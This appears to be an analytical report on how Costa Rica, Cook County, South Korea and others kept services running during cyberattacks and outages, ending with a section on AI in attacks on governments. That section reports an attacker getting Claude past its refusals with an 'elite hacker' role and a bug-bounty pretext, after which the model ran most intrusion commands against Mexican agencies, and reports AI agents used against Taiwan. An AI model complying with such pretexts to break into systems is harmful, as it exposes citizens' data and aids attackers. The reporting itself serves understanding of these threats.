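Neighbouring countries had to cooperate, because their customs systems normally exchange data with TICA. On 21 April, Nicaragua's customs service issued instructions that would apply until the outage ended (*Medidas ante los inconvenientes en la operación del sistema informático TICA*, 2022). A regional contingency plan followed the next day. SIECA, the secretariat for Central American economic integration, then built a substitute electronic form for Costa Rica's exports to the region. It finished the form on 25 April, a week after TICA stopped, and Costa Rica announced three days later that it would adopt it, according to Radio América,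 a Honduran broadcaster. SIECA, an outside body whose own systems still worked, was able to build this partial replacement far sooner than the ministry could restore TICA.

### Exports left while imports waited

Costa Rican customs gave priority to exports. On 20 April a removals company was still reporting that the contingency plan covered only exports, according to The Mover's *Customs processes interrupted in Costa Rica* (2022). However, the circulars issued by that evening also dealt with imports.

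This order made sense because fresh produce spoils if it misses its ship. Imports also usually require an officer to check how much duty the importer owes, and a mistake can cost the state money.

Exports seem to have kept moving. The customs director said on 25 April that no export container had missed its ship for lack of customs authorisation (Aduana News, *Costa Rica reports on the operation of customs*, 2022). The Peñas Blancas crossing into Nicaragua had handled 1,101 vehicles, 511 of them with exports, and the port of Limón had shipped all its scheduled exports. The agency that ran the fallback supplied these figures and gave no normal volumes for comparison. The director's statement also doesn't cover containers that missed a ship for other reasons, such as a queue at the border. SIECA's chief of staff acknowledged queues and delays at Peñas Blancas and blamed them on the manual procedures.

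Importers fared much worse. Aduana News' *Costa Rica* (2022) describes how customs offices opened at the weekend and let bonded warehouses receive and clear cargo. But on 3 May business associations said that approval to move a container was taking three or four days. The credit rating agency Moody's reported in *FAQ on the sovereign credit implications of recent cyberattacks* (2022) that non-perishable imports had been stuck in the ports for 20 to 25 days. This longer figure probably covers a shipment's whole time in port, not just the wait for approval. Moody's also expected a shortage of containers approved for transport to cause bottlenecks well into the summer.

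The outage also affected car owners, because the National Registry uses electronic customs declarations to register imported vehicles. Its *Procedimiento de inscripción de vehículos por contingencia* shows that the registry could not receive these declarations electronically until TICA returned on 24 June, and that it also lost access to data on tax exemptions. The registry had to write a contingency procedure even though Conti had not encrypted its systems.

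### Taxes through the banks

From late April to mid-June, the government told taxpayers to pay through their local banks. According to Moody's, initial reports indicated that it was able to collect payments this way. It also postponed many deadlines, so that taxes due in March, April or May became payable by the end of June or July, depending on the tax.

Banks can accept tax payments but cannot check whether the amounts are right. President Chaves said in mid-May that the state did not know who was paying their taxes correctly. The fallback therefore preserved some of the state's income but little of its ability to enforce tax law. The tax authority, the Dirección General de Tributación (2022), also suspended many of its procedures, along with deadlines that affected its audits.

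Moody's describes the tax platform that opened on 13 June as a new payment portal, while the ministry presented it as the return of the existing system, ATV. By then, the ministry had reset its whole IT infrastructure and cleaned more than 3,000 computers.

Taxpayers then had to catch up. PwC's *Tax and Legal News Resolucion N DGT R 018 2022* (2022) states that the tax authority wanted overdue returns filed in order of the month they were due, to keep its records orderly. Officials were slower to resume normal work. EY reports that the legal deadlines for requests made through ATV resumed only on 26 June, and those for the ministry's public look-up service on 12 July. If the attack had left staff with more work than they could handle, the authority could extend its own deadlines and notify the taxpayer.

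The social security fund, which collects health and pension contributions, needed similar measures after Hive attacked it on 31 May. It gave employers until 10 June to report their May payrolls. For a time, self-employed people could not pay because the fund could not issue their bills. Borrowers with mortgages from its pension scheme paid into designated bank accounts and reported the payments by email. Bank transfers were a good fallback for fixed instalments like these because borrowers already knew what they owed.

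### Repeating an old payroll

The Finance Ministry could not update the state payroll, so it used earlier payrolls to pay public employees. Chaves described this as paying salaries "almost blindly".

Repeating an earlier payroll gives the right amount to anyone whose pay has not changed. But if a ministry repeats its March payroll in May, a teacher hired in April gets nothing, one who took on extra classes gets too little, and one who left in April still gets a full salary. The number of errors grows every month as more people start, leave or change their hours.

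Schools were hit hard, probably because they employ many temporary and substitute teachers. The education ministry estimated that the problem had affected 16,000 of its workers, of whom 3,000 had received no pay. Dozens of them protested on 17 May, a month after the attack. The finance ministry supplied a form that staff could fill in by hand to update people's pay, but the corrections were slow.

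| Date in 2022 | Step towards correcting education workers' pay |
|---|---|
| 17 May | Workers protest in the streets |
| 21 May | The government promises unions to pay what it owes and to recover overpayments later |
| 27 May | The constitutional court upholds more than 200 workers' petitions and orders the state to reconcile their pay within a month |
| 30 May | The government announces a special payroll of more than 6 billion colones |

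The special payroll covered 25,618 pending changes, averaging about 234,000 colones (roughly $350) each. That is a serious sum for somebody who has gone weeks without pay. The changes outnumbered the workers first reported, perhaps because some people had several corrections outstanding or because errors had continued to build up.

The government was right to pay from old payrolls, since the alternative was to pay nobody, but it should have had a quick way to handle exceptions. If each school had been able to send a short list of staff who had joined, left or had their details change, the treasury could have corrected the old payroll before each payday. The hand-filled form did roughly this, but only after people had gone unpaid.

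Overpayments are harder to correct than underpayments. The state can settle an underpayment with one transfer, but to recover an overpayment it has to take money from someone who may have spent it. Chaves warned that the payroll systems were not flexible enough to recover the excess. It is unclear how much the state overpaid or recovered.

### What did the outage cost?

Business groups put the losses from Costa Rica's customs disruption at about $30 million a day, and Moody's cites local media reports of $38 million. The country's exporters' union put them at more than $500 million in the first week, a figure the freight company Expeditors repeated in *Alleged Cyberattack on Costa Rican Treasury and Customs Systems* (2022). That is over $70 million a day, yet customs said that same week that it was authorising every export container on time. Both statements could be true only if exporters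 lost money mainly through queues and missed orders, or if the union counted late goods as losses.

Moody's expected the economic costs to be "relatively small" and kept its 2022 growth forecast at 4.0%. This is hard to reconcile with the daily loss figures. TICA was down for 68 days, so losses of $30–38 million a day would total about $2.0–2.6 billion. Moody's equates $569 million with 0.8% of GDP, which implies a GDP of roughly $71 billion. The losses would then be about 3–4% of annual GDP, enough to cancel most of the forecast growth.

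The daily figures probably include goods that were delayed but not lost. Moody's puts international trade at 9% of economic activity, or around $18 million a day for an economy of that size. A daily loss of $38 million would be about twice the sector's entire output, even though much of its cargo was still moving. Factories and shops waiting for supplies also lost money, but those losses are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

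Suppose an importer has goods worth $50,000 stuck in port for 20 days, and storage and extra transport cost $150 a day. The delay costs $3,000, plus any sales the importer loses for good. If it loses none, counting the goods' full value as a loss would overstate the damage more than sixteenfold. The full value is the right figure for fresh food that rots in port.

Moody's forecast has weaknesses too. The agency published it on 30 June, before anyone could measure the attack's full effect, and still said there was no date for TICA's return, although the system had reopened six days earlier. Moody's also thought the attack might slightly reduce tax revenue, and saw a risk that the budget deficit would exceed its forecast of 4.8% of GDP.

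Annual figures for revenue, trade and growth are a poor test of either view. They reflect the attack along with everything else that happened in 2022, including the recovery from the pandemic and rising prices, which increase tax receipts even if people buy no more. They can also look good after two months of severe disruption, because they don't show delays within the year. A tax due in April but paid in July counts in full towards the year's revenue, and a container that arrived in May and cleared in June counts towards the year's imports.

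Monthly figures are more useful. If imports fell in April and May, a similar-sized rise in June and July would mean that most of the trade was only delayed, while no rebound would mean that companies probably lost it. These figures would still leave out costs such as overtime, storage fees and the interest an unpaid teacher owes on a loan.

### How cash and credit bought time

Costa Rica could postpone taxes and keep paying salaries partly because it had money available. According to Moody's, the government's cash position was stronger than in late 2018, when it needed an emergency loan from the central bank. On 25 March 2022, about three weeks before the encryption, it gained access to $284 million from the International Monetary Fund. The timing was lucky, since the money came from a programme agreed in 2021. The government was also able to issue debt at home during the outage.

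The attack disrupted the collection of income taxes and customs revenue, which together had brought in about 8.3% of GDP in 2021, or roughly $16 million a day. If both had stopped completely, $284 million would have covered the loss for about two and a half weeks. The money lasted longer because the banks were still collecting some of the tax.

An invented example shows how much even a crude way of collecting taxes is worth. A government spends $30 million a day, normally collects the same amount, and has $600 million in cash and available loans. After an attack, the number of days it can keep paying everyone is 600 ÷ (30 − daily receipts):

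- if it collects nothing, the money lasts 20 days;
- if it collects half its normal revenue, the money lasts 40 days;
- if it collects 80%, the money lasts 100 days.

Raising revenue from half to 80% of normal makes the reserves last 60 days longer, which is three times as long as they would last with no revenue. Setting up simple bank payments in the first week is therefore better than waiting for a portal that can also check every return.

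Postponing tax deadlines spares taxpayers from penalties for missing a deadline they could not meet, but it reduces receipts just when the government needs them. The permanent cost is small if people pay later. A government that borrows at 6% a year loses about 1% of a payment that arrives two months late. But if the government cannot borrow, even a short delay may stop it from paying wages, so a poorer or more indebted state would be less able to postpone taxes than Costa Rica was.

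Moody's thought Costa Rica's ability to operate without its main digital services showed some resilience, and noted that the attack had not caused social unrest. Teachers did protest, but there was no unrest at the national level. The government was less successful at protecting workers whose pay was missing from the old files than at protecting its own solvency.

### RECOPE's manual fuel sales

In November 2024 attackers struck RECOPE, the state company that supplies Costa Rica's fuel. Its staff could still sell fuel by hand, but they had trouble getting the records back into the computers, much as the Finance Ministry had two and a half years earlier.

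Arias Solano, who ran RECOPE's project management department, describes the aftermath in *Informe de gestion* (2024). The ransomware did not affect SAP, the software that RECOPE uses for its accounts, sales and payroll. But SAP could not work normally because the company, as part of its response to the attack, shut down all the links between SAP and other systems, such as those of the banks, the fuel-loading bays and the gauges on storage tanks.

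RECOPE staff recorded several days of sales by hand. They and outside consultants then had to design templates and write programs to import the backlog into SAP. RECOPE could have prepared both in advance but had not, which suggests it had planned better for selling without computers than for reconciling the records afterwards.

Other manual work continued for longer. In his report, signed in mid-January 2025, Arias Solano lists 16 links in order of priority and marks only the three for bank balances, electronic invoices and exchange rates as ready. Staff were entering some payments and contracts by hand, which caused delays and made them harder to trace in SAP. They were also manually checking the permits that limit how much fuel fishermen can buy. More than six weeks after the attack, the accounts department still had serious trouble closing its books, partly because it needed the tank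 measurements to work out how much fuel the company held.

Payroll at RECOPE seems to have gone better than at the Finance Ministry in 2022. Consultants worked on site to process wages, the Christmas bonus and other year-end payments, and Arias Solano says they handled the priorities. RECOPE had an easier task because it is a single company and the ransomware had not affected its payroll software. Its experience is therefore weak evidence that Costa Rica's public bodies had become better at paying people during a lockout, and gives little sign that they had become better at clearing up afterwards.

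### Cook County's courts

The courts of Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, have been working on paper since an attack on Thanksgiving Day, 26 November 2026. The attack disabled the public website for looking up cases and the system that processes court filings. County officials confirmed that it involved ransomware, and a second county department was dealing with a cyberattack, according to CBS News' *Cyberattack blamed for outages of Cook County's online court system, GIS mapping service*.

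Henderson (2026) reported in *'Cybersecurity incident' causes circuit court's paper-only switch* that hearings at a circuit court went ahead as scheduled, but lawyers had to file documents on paper and expect delays. A hearing mainly needs a judge, the parties and their documents, so it can take place without a computer. Searching for a case is much harder without one, because paper files have to be found one at a time.

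The chief judge issued an emergency order on 29 November, three days after the attack. *Ransomware Knocked a Major US Court System Back to Paper* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the order required the clerk's office to accept paper filings in every type of case, including those that lawyers normally have to file electronically. Without such an order, a lawyer who filed on paper might have met a deadline but broken the rule on how to file. Costa Rica's customs circulars served the same purpose for traders. The order also allowed filing by certified mail, which gives senders dated proof of posting and saves them from queuing at a courthouse.

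On 3 December the chief judge said services would return in stages, starting with filing, but online records came back first. CBS News' *Cook County courts to restore one of two disabled online platforms* reported that one platform would return on Saturday 5 December, and Focal News' *Cook County Court Online Records Partially Restored After Cyberattack, E-Filing Still Down* (2026) confirmed that day that people could see some records again. Lawyers still had to file on paper.

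Court staff have reportedly been told to expect an outage of about three weeks, although officials have not confirmed this. When the outage ends, staff will have to enter every paper filing from 22 courthouses into the electronic record while new cases keep arriving.

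## How did hospitals and disease reporting carry on?

Paper records cannot replace the information already stored on a hospital's computers, such as a patient's medications or last year's scan. Costa Rica's public hospitals had to work without most of this information for almost three months in 2022. South Korea's disease control agency lost its reporting system for a month in 2025. The agency mainly needed new information, and it had a substitute running within a day.

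### The attack of 31 May

The Costa Rican Social Security Fund (CCSS), which runs the public hospitals and clinics, insured about 87% of the population in 2022. It kept patients' records in a single national system called EDUS.

Hive attacked the Costa Rican Social Security Fund in the early hours of 31 May 2022, while the Finance Ministry was still recovering from the Conti attack. The first report came from a hospital in Heredia, where staff found that patients' files appeared empty, according to The Tico Times' *Hacking of Costa Rican Social Security Fund Affects Hospital* (2022). Printers at some hospitals began producing pages of meaningless symbols. The fund switched off all its systems, and on 2 June Hive demanded $5 million in bitcoin.

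On the first day the fund's president, Álvaro Ramos, said the attack had affected 30 of 1,500 servers and he expected the health platform to be down for several days, Rappler reported. A day later he raised the count to more than 800 servers and 9,000 computers. *Ataque cibernético al Hospital Ciudad Neily, Caja Costarricense Seguro Social, acciones realizadas*, a hospital study by Leandro Ulloa (2023), gives the final figures. The attack damaged 847 of 996 servers (85%) and about 9,600 of 39,650 terminals (computers, tablets and similar devices), which is 24%, although the study prints 27%. The total number of servers is also uncertain. If Ramos's figure of 1,500 is right, the attack damaged 56% of them, which would fit Q Costa Rica's report that it hit more than half.

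On the first day, 4,871 people missed medical appointments, and another 12,000 did on the second. *Expediente Digital Único en Salud (EDUS) de Costa Rica* (Ochoa Chaves, Jiménez Alvarado and Martínez de Lemos, 2023), a study of the digital record for the Inter-American Development Bank, cites a much lower figure of just over 500 cancellations on the first day. This may be an early count, or it may cover only the appointments that the fund itself cancelled.

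Most services continued in some form. The fund reviewed 108 of its health establishments and found 96% of hospital services working under a contingency plan. The attack disrupted laboratories most, leaving only 45% operating normally, and affected 37% of pharmacy services. KrebsOnSecurity published a handwritten sign in which one clinic's pharmacy staff told patients they could not dispense any prescriptions until further notice.

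On 3 June the national ombudsman asked the fund how it would reschedule the lost appointments and whether it had a contingency plan, according to Defensoría de los Habitantes' *Defensoría preocupada por afectación en servicios de salud* (2022). It was difficult to say how they would be rescheduled because the appointment system was down too. The fund opened telephone lines at 163 establishments where patients could ask whether their appointments were going ahead.

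### Why the contingency record went down too

The fund had a second version of the digital health record, called EDAC, for use when EDUS was unavailable. It switched EDAC off too, as a security measure.

EDAC, the hospitals' digital substitute, could help if a server failed. After an intrusion, however, staff would have had to open it from computers that might be infected, over a network the intruder might still be using, which could have exposed the second copy to the same damage. Hospitals went back to paper because paper files aren't connected to those computers or that network.

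Shared logins create a similar problem. Cabello Cano's *El expediente digital único en salud* describes a module called MISE that managed users and access rights for many of the fund's systems. Hospital staff later needed new MISE credentials before they could use EDUS again. It is unclear whether EDAC also relied on MISE. If it did, the fund could not have trusted EDAC before replacing those credentials.

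The records seem to have survived the attack intact, possibly because of the shutdown. The fund said the attackers had not stolen or altered any personal data in EDUS. When its patient app returned on 22 July, the fund said the app used the same database as before the attack. Most doctors still could not open the records until late August, because the fund first had to clean the computers and replace the passwords that staff used for access. Ireland's health service had faced much the same work a year earlier.

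### Three months at Ciudad Neily

Ciudad Neily's hospital has 77 beds and serves about 50,000 people in southern Costa Rica. Leandro Ulloa, a doctor there, recorded how the hospital ran from 31 May to 31 August. The attack damaged nine of its ten servers and 120 of its 315 terminals, including those in the emergency department, the wards and the operating rooms. Managers had every computer switched off and disconnected, then met daily to decide what to do next.

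| Service | First weeks | Changes by 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department and wards | Paper records | Digital record returned on 20 August (emergency) and 24 August (wards) |
| Outpatient clinics | Handwritten notes, no dates for new appointments | Staff were to phone patients once the booking system returned |
| Laboratory | Manual tests, each reported separately | Automated testing and digital reports from June |
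| Pharmacy | Paper prescriptions, dispensed the next day | Labels and stock control in July; main system in August, without its old data |
| Imaging | Portable X-ray machines; ultrasound | CT scans read from DVDs in June; dental X-rays saved to CDs in July |
| Staff pay | Clerks redid pending changes in a dedicated office | Personnel systems returned in August |

Several services each depended on one computer kept off the network. Staff wrote ultrasound reports on one, and another, with its own printer, produced the instructions that go on medicines. In June the hospital bought a DVD reader so that radiologists could view CT scans on a separate computer. Working this way was slow, but malware elsewhere in the hospital could not reach these computers.

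Some undamaged equipment could not work without the network, including the fluoroscope, which shows moving X-ray images, and, until July, the dental X-ray machine. Radiologists could not open earlier images, and doctors could not see earlier laboratory results. Surgeons did only day surgery and priority operations. The hospital did any tests needed for an operation the day before, so that the results would be ready.

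The pharmacy could not process electronic prescriptions written before the attack or track its stock. The hospital also had no email, so staff sent messages and maintenance requests by WhatsApp.

### Patients without a history

Staff at other hospitals and clinics also struggled with missing patient histories. Ochoa Chaves and colleagues held a discussion with thirteen CCSS employees from different regions. One recalled that in the first week they had to see 200 or 300 people a day, many of whom could not name their medicines. Others described patients who arrived for a check-up without knowing why they had been asked to come. Doctors had to prolong some patients' care because they could not see the test results needed to decide on treatment.

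When it became clear that EDUS would be down for days, hospitals took their old paper files out of storage, but this helped only partly. Hospitals had cut archive staff since going digital, so managers had to reassign staff to find the files. Younger employees had to learn the paper system from scratch. The files also stopped when each hospital had gone digital, often three or four years earlier, so many young children had no paper file and staff had to start one.

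Thirteen people are too few to show how common these problems were. But the problems follow from how the fund kept its records, so other hospitals probably had them too. They also get worse the longer a digital system works well, because the old paper files become less useful and fewer employees remember how to use them. If the attack had come a year after the hospitals went digital, the files would have been only a year out of date.

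### Returning to the digital record

Ciudad Neily's emergency department began using EDUS again at midnight on 20 August, 81 days after the attack. The hospital had first reformatted its infected machines, updated the others, given staff stronger passwords and obtained the fund's certification for its computers. Nationally, 130 of 147 health units (88%) had EDUS working after almost three months, according to QCostarica's *CCSS enables EDUS in health centers after almost three months*.

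For four days the emergency department was digital while the wards were on paper, so staff had to print the records of every patient they admitted. The wards went digital at 6 a.m. on 24 August. EDUS still listed the patients who had been in hospital on 31 May, so clerks first discharged them in the system, then entered the people who had come and gone during the outage. Patients who were in hospital that morning kept their paper files until they left, while new arrivals got digital ones.

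This rule was sensible because it avoided splitting a patient's treatment between two records mid-stay and let the wards start without waiting for clerks to type up three months of notes. But entering an admission and a discharge does not put the clinical notes into EDUS, so a doctor who later wants the details of a stay in July may still have to find the paper.

The hospital never recovered some of its data. The attack destroyed the main pharmacy system's data, so that system restarted empty, and outstanding maintenance requests were also lost. The servers had also held the backups of all the hospital's computers. Files that employees' computers synchronised to OneDrive, Microsoft's cloud storage, after the attack were encrypted there too. Leandro Ulloa recommends keeping backups on equipment separate from the network, which would have addressed both weaknesses. She does not list the archive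 of medical images or the vaccination and disease surveillance systems among the restored systems.

### Did the Spanish program protect computers?

After Conti's attacks in April, the fund had begun installing microCLAUDIA, the anti-ransomware program donated by Spain. Leandro Ulloa found that every infected terminal at her hospital either lacked the program or had an outdated copy. They had also all been on when the attack began or had joined the network afterwards.

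This may be weak evidence that the program works, because the same result would be expected if the program did nothing and hardly any computers had it. Only 13 of the fund's more than 40,000 terminals reportedly did. If the hospital had the program at the same rate, and infections struck at random, there would be about a 96% chance that all 120 infected terminals lacked it.

The missing figure is the number of terminals at Ciudad Neily with a current copy. Suppose that the program is useless and that the attack infected 120 of the 315 terminals at random:

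- if one terminal had a current copy, it would escape infection by luck 62% of the time;
- if ten had one, all ten would escape by luck less than 1% of the time.

Ten healthy computers with the program would therefore be much better evidence than one. But something else could still explain why they escaped. The attack came at night, when many office computers were off. A department that updates its software might also turn off its machines or use safer passwords. A fair test would compare equally exposed computers with and without the program, meaning ones that were switched on, connected to the same part of the network and running similar software.

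The figures from Ciudad Neily do not show how much protection the program gave, though it may well have worked. The hospital had good reason to install it everywhere before reconnecting, because it cost little and could stop a second infection.

### South Korea reports diseases by phone and online form

The Daejeon fire of 26 September 2025 shut down the system that South Korean doctors and laboratories use to report infectious diseases. The system came back on 28 October, 32 days later. The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency (KDCA) needed to keep receiving reports during the outage because an outbreak can grow substantially in a month.

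South Korea already sorted diseases by urgency, and the agency gave each group a different fallback:

- For Class 1 diseases, such as viral haemorrhagic fevers, doctors must report immediately. They phoned the agency's existing 1339 hotline, which normally answers the public's questions.
- For Class 2 and 3 diseases, such as measles and hepatitis, the limit is 24 hours. Doctors phoned or faxed their local health centre, which entered the cases in an online form from the South Korean company Naver.
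- For Class 4 diseases, such as influenza, a sample of clinics reports weekly. They filled in a standard spreadsheet and uploaded it through Google Forms.

The hotline took over within hours and the online forms were ready within a day. The agency chose Google's product for Class 4 because it let clinics upload a file directly. If a cluster of Class 2 or 3 cases appeared, health-care providers had to phone the agency's emergency centre at once.

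The Naver form collected only essentials, including the disease, the patient's age range, the reporting date and the number of cases. It left out names, birth dates and identity numbers, so a leak from a commercial service would have exposed little. Analysts reviewed the entries in a central spreadsheet, and regional offices phoned health centres about anything doubtful. The agency published its weekly reports on Class 4 diseases throughout the outage.

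### 3,913 cases out of 4,098

After the system returned, local health centres had three weeks to enter the official notifications from the outage. The agency then compared the restored system's total for 21 Class 2 and 3 diseases with the total from the temporary form. The system contained 4,098 cases, and the form had recorded 3,913, or 95% of that number.

| Disease | Restored system | Temporary form | Form as share of restored |
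|---|---|---|---|
| Chickenpox | 1,772 | 1,663 | 94% |
| Scarlet fever | 810 | 809 | 100% |
| Mumps | 503 | 506 | 101% |
| Hepatitis C | 401 | 350 | 87% |
| Whooping cough | 98 | 84 | 86% |
| Measles | 35 | 34 | 97% |
| All 21 diseases | 4,098 | 3,913 | 95% |

The agency also reported a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of totals. A correlation of 1 means that the pairs of numbers fall exactly on a rising straight line, which can happen even when the numbers in each pair differ. If the form had captured exactly half the cases of every disease, the correlation would still have been 1.

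The correlation also depends mainly on the most common diseases. Chickenpox is far more common than tetanus in any month, so even two very rough counts would both show many cases of chickenpox and few of tetanus. If the form had missed all 98 cases of whooping cough, the correlation would still have been above 0.99.

In the totals, chickenpox and hepatitis C account for 160 of the 185 missing cases. The agency thinks laboratories probably confirmed the missing cases and reported them through the usual route after the system came back. This is plausible for hepatitis C, which requires a laboratory test. It is less obvious for chickenpox, which doctors can often recognise from the rash. Health centres may have left some chickenpox cases off the form. Mumps has a small difference in the other direction, perhaps because of duplicates or cases that doctors later ruled out.

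The close totals are good evidence that the temporary form captured most of what doctors reported, but they can't show how many cases went unreported or how quickly officials acted. If a busy doctor never reported a case during the outage, it would probably be missing from both counts, because health centres filled the restored system with notifications they had received at the time. A measles case that reached the agency a week late also counts the same as one that arrived within hours, although a week's delay could let an outbreak spread. The agency had no formal measure of response times during the outage.

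### Why a hospital cannot copy the Korean solution

The disease agency's fallback worked partly because it required so little information. A case count is useful even without patients' histories, and a health centre can enter it in a minute. The agency could also design the form after the outage began, because it only had to count cases from then on. A doctor in Ciudad Neily could not have learned from a form designed in June what dose of a heart drug a patient had been taking in May.

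The tools also didn't depend on the failed system, because Naver and Google ran the forms on their own computers and health workers could open them on a phone. After the fire, health centres still had uninfected computers and a working internet connection, whereas Costa Rica's hospitals had lost much of their own equipment as well as the central record.

As in the Korean task, Ciudad Neily's hospital staff had to report infectious diseases, and they did so on paper slips that they counted and kept at the hospital. They were already using WhatsApp on their phones, so they could probably have sent anonymous counts through an online form. That would have let the national authorities see an outbreak sooner, even if every patient's record stayed on paper.

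Errors also matter more in a patient's record than in disease statistics. The agency can still see whether chickenpox cases are rising if its count is 6% too low, but a patient's record that is 94% complete may be missing the allergy that makes a common antibiotic dangerous. Hospitals therefore need to prepare a fallback record of selected facts about each patient before an outage.

### Did patients die because of the outages?

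The best evidence on deaths comes from the United States. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) combines a list of ransomware attacks with claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. An earlier version (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counts 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

Neprash and colleagues compared attacked hospitals with others before and during each attack. In the published version, the others were hospitals that gangs attacked at least five weeks later, according to the appendix. This makes the comparison fairer, because attacked hospitals tend to be larger and less rural than average, while the exact week of an attack is largely a matter of chance.

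Hospital admissions and visits fell by 17–24% in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Deaths in hospital rose by 34–38% among patients who were already there when the attack began. Ambulances take some emergencies elsewhere during an attack, so patients who arrive afterwards may be healthier or sicker than usual. The figure for deaths avoids this distortion because it covers only patients admitted before anyone knew about the attack.

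The death rate among hospitalised Medicare patients rose from about three per 100 to four, according to SecureWorld (2024). SecureWorld also reported the earlier version's estimate of 42 to 67 extra deaths in total, which is roughly one for every two to four attacked hospitals. The estimate leaves out patients with other insurance, so the full number is probably higher. The earlier version also found that the increase was greatest in the most severe attacks and among Black patients.

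*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of English hospitals, found that hospitals affected by the WannaCry ransomware in 2017 had higher death rates that year, after allowing for factors such as staffing and crowding. It is hard to tell whether the attack caused the difference, because it disrupted hospitals for days and the death rates cover a whole year. Hospitals with outdated computers may also have had other weaknesses that raised their death rates.

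*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 studies from 13 countries and identifies two groups at particular risk. The first is people with a stroke, cardiac arrest or major injury, for whom a delay of minutes or hours can be decisive. The second is patients, such as those with cancer or diabetes, who depend on digital equipment or regular prescriptions and can deteriorate quickly without them. The review lists 316 harms, which are reported problems, not a count of patients, and more than half come from Reddit posts. The studies measured such different things that the reviewers could not combine them into one estimate. The review does not cover Costa Rica, perhaps because it included only articles available in English.

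The American death rates cannot simply be applied to Costa Rica. Most of the American hospitals were treating their usual number of patients again within three weeks, while Ciudad Neily's wards were on paper for 85 days. Staff may have become better at working on paper, which would reduce the danger to each patient, but postponed operations and missed check-ups would have kept building up. Harm from a late diagnosis may appear only years later, and would not show up in a count of hospital deaths.

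An American hospital under attack can also send patients to its neighbours. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and found no sign of a rise in deaths among the patients those hospitals admitted. In Costa Rica, the nearest public hospital had lost its digital records too. Private hospitals and a state insurer's trauma hospital were still available but were much smaller than the public system.

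No comparable estimate of deaths appears to exist for Costa Rica. In mid-August 2022 the fund still did not know how the attack had affected its waiting lists, according to a newspaper report cited by Ochoa Chaves and colleagues. Deaths would be difficult to study even now, because the whole public system lost its records on the same day, so researchers have no unaffected public hospitals for comparison. Earlier summers are an imperfect comparison because the pandemic distorted them.

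## What has AI changed in attacks on governments so far?

AI has helped attackers break into government networks with fewer people and less effort, but nobody has publicly traced a months-long national lockout to it. Some attackers use an AI model to explain an unfamiliar system or write a short program. Others use an AI agent, which is a model that carries out a long task by using software tools and choosing its own next steps.

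A victim sees only what happens on its own machines, where a command from an AI agent looks much like one from a person. The best evidence of what AI did therefore comes from cases in which investigators recovered the attacker's files.

### One attacker, nine Mexican agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker used two commercial AI products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to break into at least nine Mexican public bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, established this from forensic material and published its full report on 10 April (VPNCentral, *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*). The victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, four state governments and Mexico City's civil registry (Claims Journal, *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data*,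 2026). Gambit had earlier counted ten agencies and a financial institution.

The attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish, told it to act as an elite hacker, and presented the work as part of a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Claude first warned the attacker about malicious intent but later complied, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts, which supports at least the claim that the attacker used Claude.

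Claude Code ran about 75% of the commands on the victims' machines, and a custom program copied data from 305 internal servers, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies*. The attacker then used GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data, as Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reported. The share of commands is a poor measure of how much skill or time the AI replaced, because listing the files in a folder and opening a new network each count as one command. The attacker still chose the targets, got round Claude's refusals and did some of the hacking by hand.

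In the Mexican attack, the hacker took 195 million citizens' records, about 150 gigabytes of data, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026). Before such AI tools existed, Conti stole more than four times as much data from Costa Rica's Finance Ministry and seriously harmed nine institutions. The Mexican attack was therefore unusual mainly because one person carried it out. Even that difference is uncertain, since the person posting for Conti claimed that only two people had attacked Costa Rica.

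Gambit described data theft and did not report a lockout. But the attacker took over hundreds of internal systems, and someone who controls a server can usually also encrypt or wipe it. The agencies may have kept their services running simply because this attacker wanted data.

### Four days in Taiwan

Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed on 13 August 2026 that overseas attackers had targeted government agencies the previous month. The attackers combined manual hacking with AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Of the government cases, this one has the firmest official confirmation, because the ministry itself investigated the attack and named a tool.

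Most of the detail comes from Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company that said it had recovered the agents' complete workspace. Dream said a team of AI agents worked together for four days, extracting officials' passwords, stealing personnel records from the justice ministry and scanning the nuclear safety agency for weaknesses. The Financial Times reported that the attackers obtained at least 85 government accounts and over 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to at least seven energy companies. Scanning is only a search for a way in, so what Dream described at the nuclear agency is less serious than a break-in.

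Outsiders cannot check these details because Dream declined to share its data with Reuters or to name the government, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). Dream also sells protection against such attacks. The ministry confirmed that the attack used both people and agents, but it did not confirm Dream's numbers. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable human operator must still have chosen the target and set the objective.

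The attackers stole data, and neither Dream nor the ministry described a locked service. However, the ministry warned that AI agents can use secondary systems, such as those for backups and testing, to get into a network. This matters for lockouts because an agent that passes through a backup server has reached the copies a government would need after an attack.

### Services switched off in Canada and Britain

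Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach in NEXCOL, its online system for issuing export permits, on 25 November 2026. It shut the system down for about three days and restored it on 28 November. Gillies (2026), in *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline*, reported that the government had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks. The foreign minister, Anita Anand, said the activity appeared to involve AI-enabled tools. The government didn't identify the attackers or say what the AI had done. It also warned that it might take other public websites offline as a precaution while it installed security updates.

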